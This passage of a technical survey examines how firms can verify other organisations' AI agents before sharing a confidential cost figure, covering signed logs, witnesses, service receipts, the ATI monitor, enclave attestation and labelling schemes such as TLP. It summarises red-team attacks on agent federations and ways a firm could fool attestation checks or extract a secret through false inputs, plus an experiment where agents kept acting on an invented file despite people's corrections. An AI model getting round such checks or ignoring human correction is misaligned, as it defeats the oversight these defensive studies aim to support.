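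The accredited laboratory would be a better signer, because it makes the measurement. It could then prove that its own equipment produced the figure, and Calder would have no opportunity to change it. A laboratory that depends on Calder for business might still be tempted to report the figure Calder wants.

### Independent witnesses

A log's operator could show Northfield one version and an auditor another, or rebuild the log without the June failure. A signature on the checkpoint doesn't prevent this, because the same key can sign both versions. A witness is a separate service that adds its own signature to a checkpoint only if the log is consistent with every earlier version the witness has seen. Northfield can refuse any checkpoint that lacks a minimum number of witness signatures, which would make it hard for Calder to rewrite its history unnoticed.

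Witnesses can confirm that a record has not changed, but not that it was true when Calder added it. They also don't sign PCM's messages or grants, so someone who stole the signer's key could still forge them.

The value of logs and witnesses as evidence depends on their independence, which is harder to arrange than to assume. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a system that preserves evidence about messages between organisations for use in later disputes. In the prototype, the log and the witness had different keys, but one process under one administrator used both. Alshammari and Bahsi acknowledge this and treat independence as a requirement that a real deployment would have to meet.

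### Receipts from the service that was called

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) assigns recording to the service that receives an agent's call. The service has observed the call, and neither the agent nor the firm that runs the agent holds the service's key. Figuera compares the service to a notary, who is present at a transaction but is not a party to it.

Under Figuera's Sello protocol, Calder's agent would call the laboratory's server with an authorisation token that contains Calder's public encryption key. The server would return the fatigue result and create a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the result. It would encrypt the receipt so that only Calder could read it. The server would then sign the receipt and publish it in a public log with witnesses. Each receipt takes up about half a kilobyte and requires less than half a millisecond of computing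 time.

A brochure figure would have no receipt from the laboratory, and Calder could not forge one, so a receipt is stronger evidence than a record from Calder's own signer. However, the protocol is designed to let an owner check on its own agent, so the receipt would go to Calder, not Northfield. Figuera suggests that a service could also encrypt receipts to a regulator, and Northfield could be added in the same way, but nobody has built this.

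For a single measurement, the laboratory could sign its report and Calder could forward it. Receipts are more useful for checking what an agent did, such as whether it requested a test of this bracket or only looked up an old result.

Figuera acknowledges several limits. A service can collude with the firm that runs the agent and sign a false receipt. A log operator can return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

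### The unit cost

All of these methods can support an integrity label, since one good record of the fatigue test is enough. Northfield's confidentiality label on the 40 euros would need evidence that nobody at Calder has passed the figure to the sales team. No single record can establish that, because the claim covers everything Calder does with the figure until next year's tender.

The log of eight records shows why selected records can't prove that something didn't happen. Calder might prove that record 6 shows its bid agent using the cost to calculate the bid, as agreed, but record 7 could be a message that sends the cost to the sales team. For records 7 and 8, Northfield would receive only the hash H78, which reveals nothing about either. Ghosh therefore lists proof of absence among the things PCM does not attempt.

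Calder could hand over all eight records instead. Northfield could then recompute the root and confirm that none of the logged records was missing. But few firms would show a competitor their whole log, and the log would cover only what Calder's software had recorded. It would not show, for example, that an employee had read the figure on a screen and phoned a colleague.

Brömme suggests a measure of how complete a set of records is:

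C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should have produced a record, and M is the number that did. N must come from a source other than the log, such as a written procedure, because otherwise an unrecorded event would be left out of both numbers. N is easy to find for fatigue tests, because a procedure can require a record of each one. It is hard to see how anyone could find N for leaks, since no procedure schedules them. Brömme also warns that even with a perfect score, events may have happened outside the system.

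Receipts fail for a similar reason. The sales team's own software would have received the leaked figure, so it would have to sign a receipt for data it was not supposed to have. Calder has no incentive to produce evidence of a leak, although it does have one to show that a test succeeded.

Northfield can at least obtain proof that Calder received the cost figure. Alshammari and Bahsi's verifier accepts a claim of receipt only if the receiver signed an explicit receipt, and does not infer receipt from a successful transmission or a log entry. If the figure later appeared in Calder's tender, the signed receipt would stop Calder from denying that it had received it. That could help Northfield claim a contractual penalty, but the receipt does not show what Calder did with the figure. Proof of which software Calder runs might narrow down what it could have done.

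Evidence can also create new leaks. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a study of audit records for agents, cautions that receipt logs can retain sensitive content and need access controls and retention limits. In PCM, the receiver sees the disclosed records in full, including the names of approvers and the tools the agent used.

Hashing gives little protection to a small number. If a log contained a plain hash of Northfield's unit cost, and Calder's sales team knew that the cost was a whole number of euros below 64, the team could hash every possibility and find the match. PCM prevents this by mixing a long random value into the hash. But once Northfield's agent reveals that value to prove the cost to Calder's bid agent, it can't revoke the proof. Anyone at Calder who obtained the message would learn that the cost was 40 euros, and the signature would show that the figure was genuine.

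## Agent Trust Infrastructure: checking another firm's agent before answering it

Northfield cannot take back its unit cost once Calder has it, so it needs to know what software will receive the figure before sending it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes putting a monitor in front of each organisation's agents to check requests from outside and refuse any that fail. The checks fall into five groups: identity, trust, attestation, policy and accountability. They run in ordinary code outside the language model, so the wording of a message cannot change the result of a check.

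A certificate alone would not be enough because an agent's identity does not show that it is running the code it claims to run (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

### A request from Calder

Each organisation in ATI runs its own certificate authority, which issues certificates only to its own agents. No authority stands above the others. Before the first request, Northfield and Calder exchange their authorities' public keys. If Calder's bid agent then asked Northfield for the housing cost, the request would go through these steps:

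1. **Signature.** Calder's agent signs the request with its private key. The agent's identifier is a hash of the matching public key, and Northfield's monitor checks that the signature and the identifier belong together.
2. **Certificate.** The agent attaches a certificate that connects its identifier to an organisation and a role. Northfield checks the certificate's signature and expiry date.
3. **Federation membership.** Northfield checks that the issuing authority is one it has accepted, and that the authority is vouching for its own organisation. A certificate from Calder's authority for an agent of the laboratory would fail.
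4. **Revocation.** Northfield checks that it has not revoked Calder. It can do this at any time without asking anyone, and it then refuses all of Calder's requests.
5. **Attestation.** Northfield checks that its own agent, which is about to answer, has the approved model, tools and system prompt.
6. **Policy.** While Northfield's agent works on the request, the monitor checks every database read and write. A request that started at Calder may read Northfield's records but may not change them.
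7. **Accountability.** Northfield's signed log records each action that the monitor allows.

The certificates are simpler than DStar's, which authorised a machine to handle one particular category of data. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed identity card that binds an agent to its developer, code package, operator and deployment context, with a separate signature for each. Someone who took over Calder's deployment then could not pass off different code as the original. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper, and its performance tests are still to come.

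Step 5 protects Northfield if someone has tampered with its own agent, but Northfield learns nothing from it about Calder's agent. Nguyen and Husain released a software package that adds a check on the calling agent. Calder's authority writes the approved model, the approved tool list and a hash of the approved prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request must carry a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which Northfield compares with the token. Nguyen and Husain examined other open-source tools in October 2026 and found none that let the receiving organisation do this check.

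However, Calder supplies both sides of that comparison, since its authority lists what is approved and its computer reports what is running. The check could catch an intruder who had edited the agent's prompt on an otherwise sound machine, but not a false report from a machine that the intruder, or Calder itself, fully controlled. An agent could also match the model, tools and prompt on the approved list but have no monitor to enforce Northfield's label.

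Even if every check succeeds, the policy in step 6 protects Northfield's records from alteration but not from misuse after someone has read them. Northfield would have to add a rule about who may read the cost.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents. Four agents handled university offices such as admissions and financial aid, and the fifth dealt with other organisations. The attack tests used two of the organisations and five language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Nguyen and Husain tried most attacks in five wordings and ran each wording three times per model, for up to 75 trials per attack. They added the groups of checks one at a time, and a panel of five models judged whether the checks had stopped each attack.

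| Attack | Check that targets it | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | identity | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | trust | 56% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | trust | 54% | 100% |
| Authority vouches for another organisation | trust | 75% | 100% |
| Harmful content from a revoked partner | trust | 37% | 93% |
| Different model substituted | attestation | 0% | 100% |
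| Tool replaced | attestation | 81% | 100% |
| System prompt edited | attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Processed transaction submitted again | policy | 15% | 75% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | policy | 16% | 71% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% with no defence to 84% with all the blocking checks. Nguyen and Husain did not run three of the attacks at every stage and inferred the missing values from how the checks work. For the other 11, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%). The checks for one request took about 174 microseconds.

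Most of the perfect scores mainly show that the code works as designed, since a program that checks expiry dates will refuse an expired certificate whichever model is behind it. The substituted model is a more interesting case because it did its job normally, and only a comparison with the approved model could reveal the substitution.

The policy checks were less reliable because they depend on what the agent does. The rule against repeated transactions, for example, looks for a transaction number, which some models left out. ATI does not try to stop prompt injection, and the share of injections stopped rose only from 51% to 52%. Two of the models resisted no injections, and another resisted 93%.

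The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of attacks, and Nguyen and Husain chose attacks that focus on the boundaries ATI checks. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the five agreed on 96% of their votes. Results for some attacks that no check targeted changed by 10 to 25 percentage points between stages, so small differences mean little.

### One program playing every organisation

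The prototype differs most from the proposed deployment at the trust boundary. All eight organisations ran inside one program on one computer, and that program both created and checked every signature. It checked a requester's key and certificate only when the request entered the federation. When the request passed from one organisation to another, the only entry check was whether the receiving organisation had revoked the sending one. In the test of an order to change another organisation's records, the identity, trust and attestation checks all took place at the organisation that sent the order.

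The experiment therefore did not test Northfield checking Calder's certificate as the request arrives. It also did not test the report on the caller's model, tools and prompt, because the results come from the simulation, not the released package. In the simulation, attestation was a comparison inside one program, with no signed report. A real deployment would send the signature and certificate with every step of a request, and attest the receiving agent each time.

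The simulation also had a single monitor covering every call at every organisation, which Northfield and Calder do not have. The policy rule against outside changes relied on that monitor to trace where a request had started. Northfield's monitor would show only that a request came from Calder. If Calder was passing on somebody else's order, Northfield would need proof of that delegation, which Nguyen and Husain leave to a real deployment.

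All the organisations in the prototype wrote to one shared log, although each entry carried the signature of the organisation where the action happened. In a deployment, each firm would keep its own log. Northfield's log would then show that it had disclosed the cost, and any record of what later happened to the figure would be in Calder's log. The prototype's log shows when old entries have been edited, but someone could delete the latest entries unnoticed. Independent witnesses could help with this.

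### How a processor vouches for a program

To avoid relying on Calder's word about its own software, Northfield needs a report that Calder's administrators cannot write. Some processors can provide one by running a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the computer's other software cannot read, and signing a statement of what they loaded there. In the standard terms for remote attestation, Calder's machine would be the attester. Northfield would be both the verifier, which checks the evidence, and the relying party, which acts on it.

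*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how this works on AMD's server processors, where the enclave is a whole virtual machine. Its authors work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software.

1. **Measurement.** A separate security processor on the chip hashes the virtual machine's initial memory as it loads, one page at a time. Each new value depends on the previous one:

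   Dᵢ = hash(Dᵢ₋₁, hash(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

The measurement is a value that would change if one byte of the loaded pages changed, or if the same pages were loaded in a different order. To check it, the verifier first sends a random number that it has not used before. The program then asks the security processor for a report containing this number, the measurement, the firmware version and various settings. The processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets built into the chip. The verifier checks that a chain of certificates connects the signing key to AMD, and that AMD has not revoked the key. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, since an old report would have a different number. Finally, it compares the measurement with an approved value. It should also refuse a machine that has outdated firmware or is in debugging mode.

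The approved value has to come from somewhere other than the machine under test. Northfield could build the program from its source code and calculate the measurement itself, but both firms' builds would have to be identical to the last byte. Even a date stored automatically in the file would make the comparison fail.

The measurement covers only what is in memory at the start. If the program reads its policy from a disk afterwards, Calder could replace the policy without changing the measurement. The policy must therefore be part of the measured program, or the program must contain the policy's hash and reject any policy that doesn't match it.

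### Agents inside enclaves

The system closest to what Northfield needs is proof-of-guardrail, from Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A developer wants to prove that a public safety filter checked an agent's answer, without revealing how the agent works. The developer puts the filter and the code around it in an enclave, which measures them. The private agent is loaded later and is not part of the measurement. For each answer, the enclave signs a report containing the measurement and this value:

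d = hash(request, answer)

Anyone with the public code, the request and the answer can check that the approved filter ran and that nobody changed the answer afterwards. Calder could use the same arrangement to keep its agent's prompt private while proving that an approved monitor surrounds the agent.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. Verification caught all 10 attempts to modify the filter's code, all 100 attempts to alter the report, and all 100 attempts to alter the answer. Running in the enclave made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower, and each report took another tenth of a second. The larger machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

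Jin and colleagues warn that the proof does not guarantee safety. One of their filters, a language model that looks for harmful content, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the code is public, a dishonest developer can study the filter and look for ways past it. The unmeasured agent might also run commands that disable the filter from inside the enclave, so they suggest restricting the agent to a prompt, with no code of its own.

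Calder would need two changes to protect Northfield's cost in this way. Jin and colleagues do not try to hide requests and answers from the developer, which here is Calder. Their agent also calls a language model over the internet, so the model's provider would receive the cost. The firms could avoid this by running a model on protected graphics processors. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of such systems, cites tests in which this protection reduced throughput by only 4% to 8%.

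Other systems protect more of the agent. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, which runs agents on protected AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors and checks a policy before each tool call. An Omega agent's messages include a commitment to its whole software configuration, which another agent can check before working with it. *AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) separates the agent program, the language model and outside applications into enclaves, each of which produces its own report. This added less than 5.15% to the running time, but the tests used hardware for personal and other local devices, not servers.

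Even with these systems, firms do not yet have a standard way to check each other. Forough and colleagues found no widely established framework that covers an agent from end to end, and they list chains of several agents as an open problem. If Calder's attested monitor passed work to a supplier's agent, the monitor's report would not cover the supplier's machine.

### Releasing 40 euros to an attested monitor

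Suppose Northfield and Calder agree on a small program that contains a monitor, the bid calculation and a fixed policy. Calder runs it in an enclave on a rented cloud server. Northfield's label on the housing cost names this program as the only permitted reader, instead of Calder's bid agent. The release works as follows:

1. Both firms read the source code, build the program and record its measurement.
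2. Calder starts the program, which creates a pair of encryption keys inside the enclave. The private key never leaves.
3. Northfield sends a fresh random number.
4. The program obtains a signed report that contains hash(random number, public key).
5. Northfield checks the report and compares the measurement with the approved value.
6. Northfield encrypts the 40 euros and the label with that public key, and sends them.
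7. The program decrypts the cost, adds Calder's 25 euros for the bracket, and keeps the total of 65 under the agreed policy.

The report has to include the public key because Calder could otherwise show Northfield a genuine report from the approved program but supply its own key. With the key included, Northfield knows that only the approved program can decrypt the figure.

This is better evidence than a signature or a log that Calder's software will obey the label. It also reduces the risk from later updates. If the program keeps its private key and the cost only in memory, restarting it erases both. A modified version would have a different measurement and a new key, so Calder would have to ask Northfield for the cost again.

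The report shows which program started, but not whether the program is correct. For example, the program might print its inputs in an error message when somebody enters a bracket cost in the wrong format, and both firms might miss this when they read the code. The measurement would still match, because it is a hash of the code with the mistake in it. The report also wouldn't show whether someone exploited the mistake after the program started. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a different approach for agents on supercomputers, which attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. That might detect misuse of a correct program, but only if the rules describe the misuse.

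A firm can also give a correct program false inputs. Suppose the program reveals as little as possible, telling Calder only whether the total is within a 70-euro limit. Calder enters a made-up bracket cost of 38 euros and learns that the total is too high, so the housing must cost more than 32. If Calder knows that the housing cost is a whole number of euros below 64, six well-chosen bracket costs are enough to find it. Calder could label each one "trusted", and the program could not detect that it was made up. The program should therefore accept only one bracket cost each time Northfield releases its own cost.

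Finally, the enclave can keep the calculation secret, but it cannot control what Calder's staff do with the results it shows them. Calder's managers will want to see the price before they approve a bid. They can then work out the housing cost by subtraction and tell the sales team. Including a margin in the price would not prevent this if the managers know the margin, as they probably would.

The agreed policy also has to require Northfield's approval for any release. If the monitor trusts its own user, as Kolluri and colleagues' does, even an attested copy would let a Calder employee release the cost.

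### If Calder owns the server

Enclaves protect against the other software on a machine, including software that its administrator controls. Asad and colleagues explain that the design still relies on whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. This is why the case above puts the program on a cloud server, where Northfield has to trust the cloud company. If the server were in Calder's own building, Northfield would have to trust Calder, the firm it wanted protection from.

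Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, reports that researchers disclosed attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from current server enclaves if the attacker has physical access to the machine. On some processors, an attacker could also obtain the key that signs attestation reports. With that key, Calder could send Northfield a report that passed every check without running the approved monitor. Sakurai does not expect robust hardware fixes soon.

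An ordinary report shows what code is running but not where. Calder could therefore rent a cloud server for show and run the program on a machine in its own building. To prevent this, Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing the machine issue a certificate listing the processor's unique number. Northfield would check that this number matches the one in the attestation evidence, which takes about five milliseconds. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also ties a protected virtual machine to a data centre, but according to Sakurai it depends on an additional security component that takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond.

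The certificate for Calder's server has to come from a company that both firms trust to keep Calder's staff away from the hardware, since a certificate from Calder would not help Northfield. The method does not protect against that company's employees. The firms would depend on an outsider, as they would with an independent signer for Proof-Carrying Messages, although the cloud company's software would not have access to the cost.

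Asad and colleagues describe an attack on an earlier generation of AMD processors that needed only software, not physical access. It obtained the secret behind the signing keys, which made it possible to forge reports. AMD patched the first step of the attack, but Northfield might sensibly refuse reports from that generation.

### Six properties of one record

Suppose Calder's program sends Northfield a signed record after the bid, stating that the program used the housing cost once and sent the price only to the customer. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) distinguishes six properties that such evidence might have. The paper is conceptual, with no prototype or benchmark, but its distinctions are useful because each property can hold while the next one fails.

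| Property | Question about the record | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the program in the enclave issue it? | Calder signed it with a different key |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | Someone altered the date |
| Shared meaning | Do both firms read its terms alike? | Calder counts a revised bid as the same use |
| Acceptability under policy | Do Northfield's rules allow it to rely on this record? | The server had outdated firmware |
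| Sufficiency of evidence | Does it support the decision Northfield has to make? | It does not cover what managers saw |
| Legal effect | What follows from it under the contract or the law? | The contract does not mention such records |

Attestation helps mainly with the first two. A measurement also helps with shared meaning, because both firms can read the same code to see what "used once" means in practice. Li and Xia treat truth as separate from all six.

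Whether the record is enough depends as much on the decision as on the record itself. It might be enough for Northfield to send Calder its next cost figure, where the worst outcome is another leak of the same kind. It would not be enough to show that Calder's sales team didn't know the cost, because an employee could have learned it from the price.

Li and Xia also ask whether evidence will still be usable after something goes wrong. If Calder's low bid leads to a dispute next year, Northfield may need to check an attestation report from a server that no longer exists, signed with a key that AMD has since revoked. Li and Xia propose keeping the original terms of a task in a fixed document and adding signed statements from each party as the work proceeds. The record would include statements that contradict one another, so that someone else can resolve the disagreement.

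Neither the processor nor the monitor can resolve it. Li and Xia hold that legal effect comes from the applicable law, a contract or a recognised form of adjudication, however good the technical evidence is. Before Northfield sends the 40 euros, the firms would have to agree which records count, who decides if the records conflict, and what Calder owes if the figure leaks.

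## Labels that depend on agreements: governments, incident responders and firms

Governments already share labelled secrets with each other, and security teams share labelled warnings about attacks with teams at other companies, mostly without inspecting one another's computers. The parties agree in advance what each label means and what a recipient may do with the data, and the labels work to the extent that people keep the agreement.

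### NATO's labels

NATO's members have different software and national markings, so they need a common way to write a label and attach it to data. STANAG 4774 covers how to write the label, and STANAG 4778 covers how to attach it. A STANAG is a standardisation agreement, which records that nations have agreed to use a technical publication. Nations can enter reservations (NATO, 2023), so a country can sign an agreement without accepting all of it.

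According to Isode (2026), a company that sells security software, the structure of the label comes from a model developed by the US National Security Agency. A label has a classification, such as Secret, and further categories that each security policy can define for itself. Fortra, another vendor, lists fields for the policy, the classification, the parties who may receive the data and the time of creation. The real standard uses XML, but the content of a similar label for Northfield's housing cost might be:

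```
policy:          Northfield
classification:  restricted
releasable to:   Calder
created:         7 October 2026
```

The policy field is the most useful one when organisations exchange data, because it identifies whose definition of "restricted" applies. *json-ism*, a format for US security markings, similarly puts the country that owns the data next to the classification.

A label also has to stay with its data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) aims to keep the connection between them consistent throughout the data's life and across organisations, and covers mechanisms of various strengths. Storing the label in the same file as the data would be a weak binding, since anybody who can edit the file can change the label. A digital signature over both would be a strong one. *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, an entry in NATO's catalogue of security products, describes software that creates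 and verifies labels under both standards.

Strong binding shows who issued a label and that nobody has moved it to other data, but it doesn't make the recipient obey it. Governments enforce labels through security clearances and criminal penalties for disclosing secrets. Northfield has no comparable power over Calder's staff.

### When "unclassified" does not mean public

A country that receives another's data has to translate the label into its own system, and matching similar words can cause serious mistakes. For example, information marked "NATO Unclassified" may be used only for official NATO purposes, although the name suggests that it may be published. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, part of the US register of information that is not classified but still needs protection, lists the marking as a controlled category.

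The American system keeps the NATO name and refers officials to the instructions that govern it. A program that looked only for the word "unclassified" might translate the label as "public" and lose the restriction.

"Official NATO purposes" is also a limit on use, like the one Northfield wants for its 40 euros. An official can judge whether a use serves NATO, and a manager can judge whether a use serves the bid, but a monitor that compares recipients with a list can't judge either.

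### The Traffic Light Protocol

Incident-response teams, which investigate and contain attacks on computer systems, need a simpler scheme than government classification. They use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), maintains. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines version 2.0, released in August 2022, which has four labels, one with a stricter variant.

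| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | the individual recipients only |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | people in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | anyone |

"Clients" here means people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. AMBER includes them so they can protect themselves. For example, a security company that learns of a new attack can warn the banks it defends.

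The sender must make sure that recipients understand the label and can follow it, and may add further restrictions. A recipient needs the sender's explicit permission to share the information more widely, a rule that NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol* repeats. This resembles the decentralised label model, in which only the owner of a restriction can loosen it, but here no software stops a recipient from sharing without permission.

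The law does not generally stop them either. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, notes that TLP is not legally binding, unlike formal classification systems. Under the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), federal agencies follow the labels on cybersecurity information that others share voluntarily, unless the labels conflict with existing law or policy. The White House acknowledged in an accompanying statement, *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024), that the government had to be clearer about how it handled such information.

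The White House also calls TLP a globally accepted practice. Wide use suggests that teams find the labels worth having, though it doesn't show how often recipients violate their restrictions. Incident responders probably have unusually good reasons to comply. They face many of the same attackers, a team that leaks one warning may not receive the next, and a warning can lose its value once everybody has fixed the fault. By contrast, Northfield's unit cost will still be valuable next year, and Calder could profit from it.

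TLP would also need to be adapted for agents. FIRST designed it mainly for people to read and lets the builders of automated exchanges decide how to use it, provided they follow the standard. If Northfield sent its cost to Calder's agent as TLP:RED, the firms would have to decide whether the individual recipient was the agent alone or also the employee who runs it and can read its logs.

TLP restricts sharing but not use. A Calder manager who received the cost under TLP:RED could keep it secret and still use it to bid 39 euros next year. Northfield could add "for this bid only", which the standard would require Calder to respect, but Northfield would have only Calder's promise.

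### Putting the label in a contract

Some groups make the promise a contractual duty. Banks and other financial firms share warnings about attacks through an organisation called FS-ISAC. Its members sign an agreement that includes its *Operating Rules*, which require them to follow FS-ISAC's version of TLP, even after they leave. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* also makes access to the service conditional on strict compliance with terms that include TLP, so a member that ignores a label can lose future warnings as well as the goodwill of other members.

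CI-ISAC (2026), a similar body in Australia, goes further and restricts use. No participant may use anything it obtains through its dealings with CI-ISAC to gain a competitive advantage over another. This is close to the term Northfield needs, although the rule applies only to cybersecurity.

Neither body would be a suitable place to exchange a unit cost. FS-ISAC forbids members to discuss prices and other competitively sensitive information, because doing so could break competition law. Northfield and Calder would need their own contract, and probably advice on whether two rivals may share cost information for a joint bid.

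### Two meanings of amber

FS-ISAC and FIRST both have a label called AMBER, but they allow different people to see the data:

- FIRST's AMBER: {the recipient's staff, its clients}
- FS-ISAC's AMBER: {the recipient's staff, its service providers}

Both require a need to know. FS-ISAC also requires the service provider to have a contractual duty of confidentiality and to need the information to reduce risks to the member.

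Suppose a bank receives an AMBER warning from FS-ISAC and forwards it to the security company that protects its network. FS-ISAC's rule allows this but restricts the warning to the bank and its providers. The bank copies the label as "TLP:AMBER", and the security company applies FIRST's definition and warns its other clients. The contract between the bank and the security company should prevent this, but the company may believe it is meeting the contract by following the label.

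The bank should have changed the label to TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which would have kept the warning inside the security company. A safe translation has to preserve the restriction, even if the label changes. Translating this way can also block useful sharing. If FS-ISAC itself published the warning as TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a bank that followed FIRST's definition could no longer forward it to the security company.

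Missing labels can cause the same confusion. CISA tells listeners in a fact sheet to treat unmarked speech as TLP:CLEAR, while FS-ISAC treats unmarked information as AMBER. Labels added locally are another risk. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* (2023), from Luxembourg's response team CIRCL, adds the tag TLP:EX:CHR for information that recipients may use without identifying its source. FIRST doesn't recognise this tag as a valid label, so software built only for the official list might drop it and reveal who had reported a vulnerability.

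Northfield and Calder could easily make the same mistake with the word "confidential". At Northfield it might mean that only the bid team may see a figure, and only for this bid, while at Calder it might mean that nobody outside the company may see it. Calder's software could then copy the word exactly and still pass the 40-euro figure to the sales team.

Management can decide what "confidential" means within a firm, but between firms the meaning depends on their agreement about how each may use the other's data. Each firm could write that agreement as rules for its own monitor, though the two firms' rules would have to match. The monitor would then check messages to a partner in the same way as messages between departments, so an agent sending a figure would not need to know whether the recipient was inside the firm.

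### Translations that leak on the return journey

A label can be translated correctly in one direction and still lose a restriction when the data comes back. Bhardwaj and Prasad (2019), in *Only Connect, Securely*, give the example of a college affiliated to a university. The college's teachers share course material with the university's teachers. Separately, a university dean shares grades with the college's dean of students. Both arrangements look harmless, but they open a new route:

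college teachers → university teachers → university dean → college dean of students

The college's rules do not allow information to flow from its teachers to its dean of students, but the information can still reach the dean through a series of permitted steps. One of those steps takes place inside the university, so the college cannot find the problem by examining only its own rules.

For data that travels in one direction only, it is enough that the translation preserves order. If one label is at least as restrictive as another before translation, it must still be so afterwards. Data that can return needs a further condition. Write α for the translation from Northfield's labels to Calder's, and γ for the translation back. Every Northfield label *l* and every Calder label *m* must then satisfy

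*l* ⊑ γ(α(*l*))  and  *m* ⊑ α(γ(*m*))

In other words, data must come home with a label at least as restrictive as the one it left with.

Suppose Northfield has two labels, "internal" for all its staff and "restricted" for the bid team, while Calder has only "confidential". Northfield translates both of its labels as "confidential". If the translation back turns "confidential" into "internal", everyone at Northfield can read the housing cost when it returns, although it was restricted to the bid team when it was sent. Translating "confidential" back as "restricted" fixes this, but then only the bid team can read a lunch menu that was sent as "internal". Bhardwaj and Prasad observe that labels can become much more restrictive over a few round trips even when the translation is secure.

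They prove that translations meeting their conditions preserve the security of both organisations. Neither organisation has to adopt the other's labels, and the analysis covers only the labels they have agreed to exchange. But the proof assumes that each side already enforces its own rules, so the analysis can reveal a faulty agreement between two honest firms but cannot detect a firm that ignores a sound one.

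### Three tiers of governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* considers how organisations might make such agreements for AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The report divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

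| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Who can act on a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation governs all of them | the organisation knows where its agents came from | that organisation |
| Federated governance | several organisations under shared rules | the shared framework | each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for the whole |
| Open environments | no central authority | verification, if there is any | each organisation for its own agents, and groups that adopt voluntary standards |

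The joint bid belongs in the federated tier. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the official summary of the report, lists what a framework for this tier might contain. Members would agree on disclosure, testing, technical standards and a way to resolve disputes, and would share systems for identity, messaging and monitoring. The summary compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two countries' regulators and air traffic controllers follow common rules.

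Attribution, or working out whose actions caused an outcome, is harder when several agents contribute. Reid and colleagues note that people may have to reconstruct the chain afterwards, depending on how the organisations designed their logs. Recording where data came from at each handoff between agents would help. If a wall thickness turned out to be wrong, Northfield could trace the figure back from its own agent to Calder's, and from there to a laboratory or a brochure. Calder would still have to record its part truthfully.

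An experiment described in the summary shows how a false record can spread without dishonesty. One of several agents sharing a file system invented a contact list. A second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The others took the file as proof that the list had existed and been damaged, and they kept trying to recover it even after people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of the file's origin might have helped, but only if the agents had checked it and given it more weight than the name.

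Reid and colleagues recommend a way to analyse risks and do not claim to have tested it. They say their controls could in principle address a failure, and they leave each organisation to choose among them. There was also little practice to learn from. After consulting industry representatives, they concluded that organisations rarely set out to build systems of agents that work together, even internally.

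Their framework also assumes that people keep to the agreed governance. It explicitly leaves out failures in which a person or organisation breaks it, which is the case that worries Northfield most. Whether Calder would keep to an agreement depends partly on what it could gain by breaking it.

### When a false label pays

A receiver learns something from a label only if honest senders are more likely to use it than dishonest ones. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers are honest. If nine in ten suppliers of both kinds write "trusted", the label is used by 72 honest suppliers and 18 dishonest ones. Of those 90 suppliers, 80% are honest, the same share as among all 100, so the buyer learns nothing from the label. If only two of the 20 dishonest suppliers write "trusted", the share rises to 72 out of 74, or 97%. The figures here and below are illustrative.

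Writing the word costs nothing, so a dishonest supplier will write it unless something makes a lie expensive. Say that a false label earns the supplier 50,000 dollars, the buyer detects 5% of false labels, and the supplier keeps the gain even when caught. A supplier that cares only about its average profit will lie unless

0.05 × penalty > 50,000 dollars

The penalty therefore has to exceed one million dollars, or 20 times the gain. If the supplier also had to give the gain back when caught, the penalty would still have to exceed 950,000. Better detection makes much more difference:

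| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the supplier keeps the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 1,000,000 dollars |
| 10% | more than 500,000 dollars |
| 25% | more than 200,000 dollars |
| 50% | more than 100,000 dollars |

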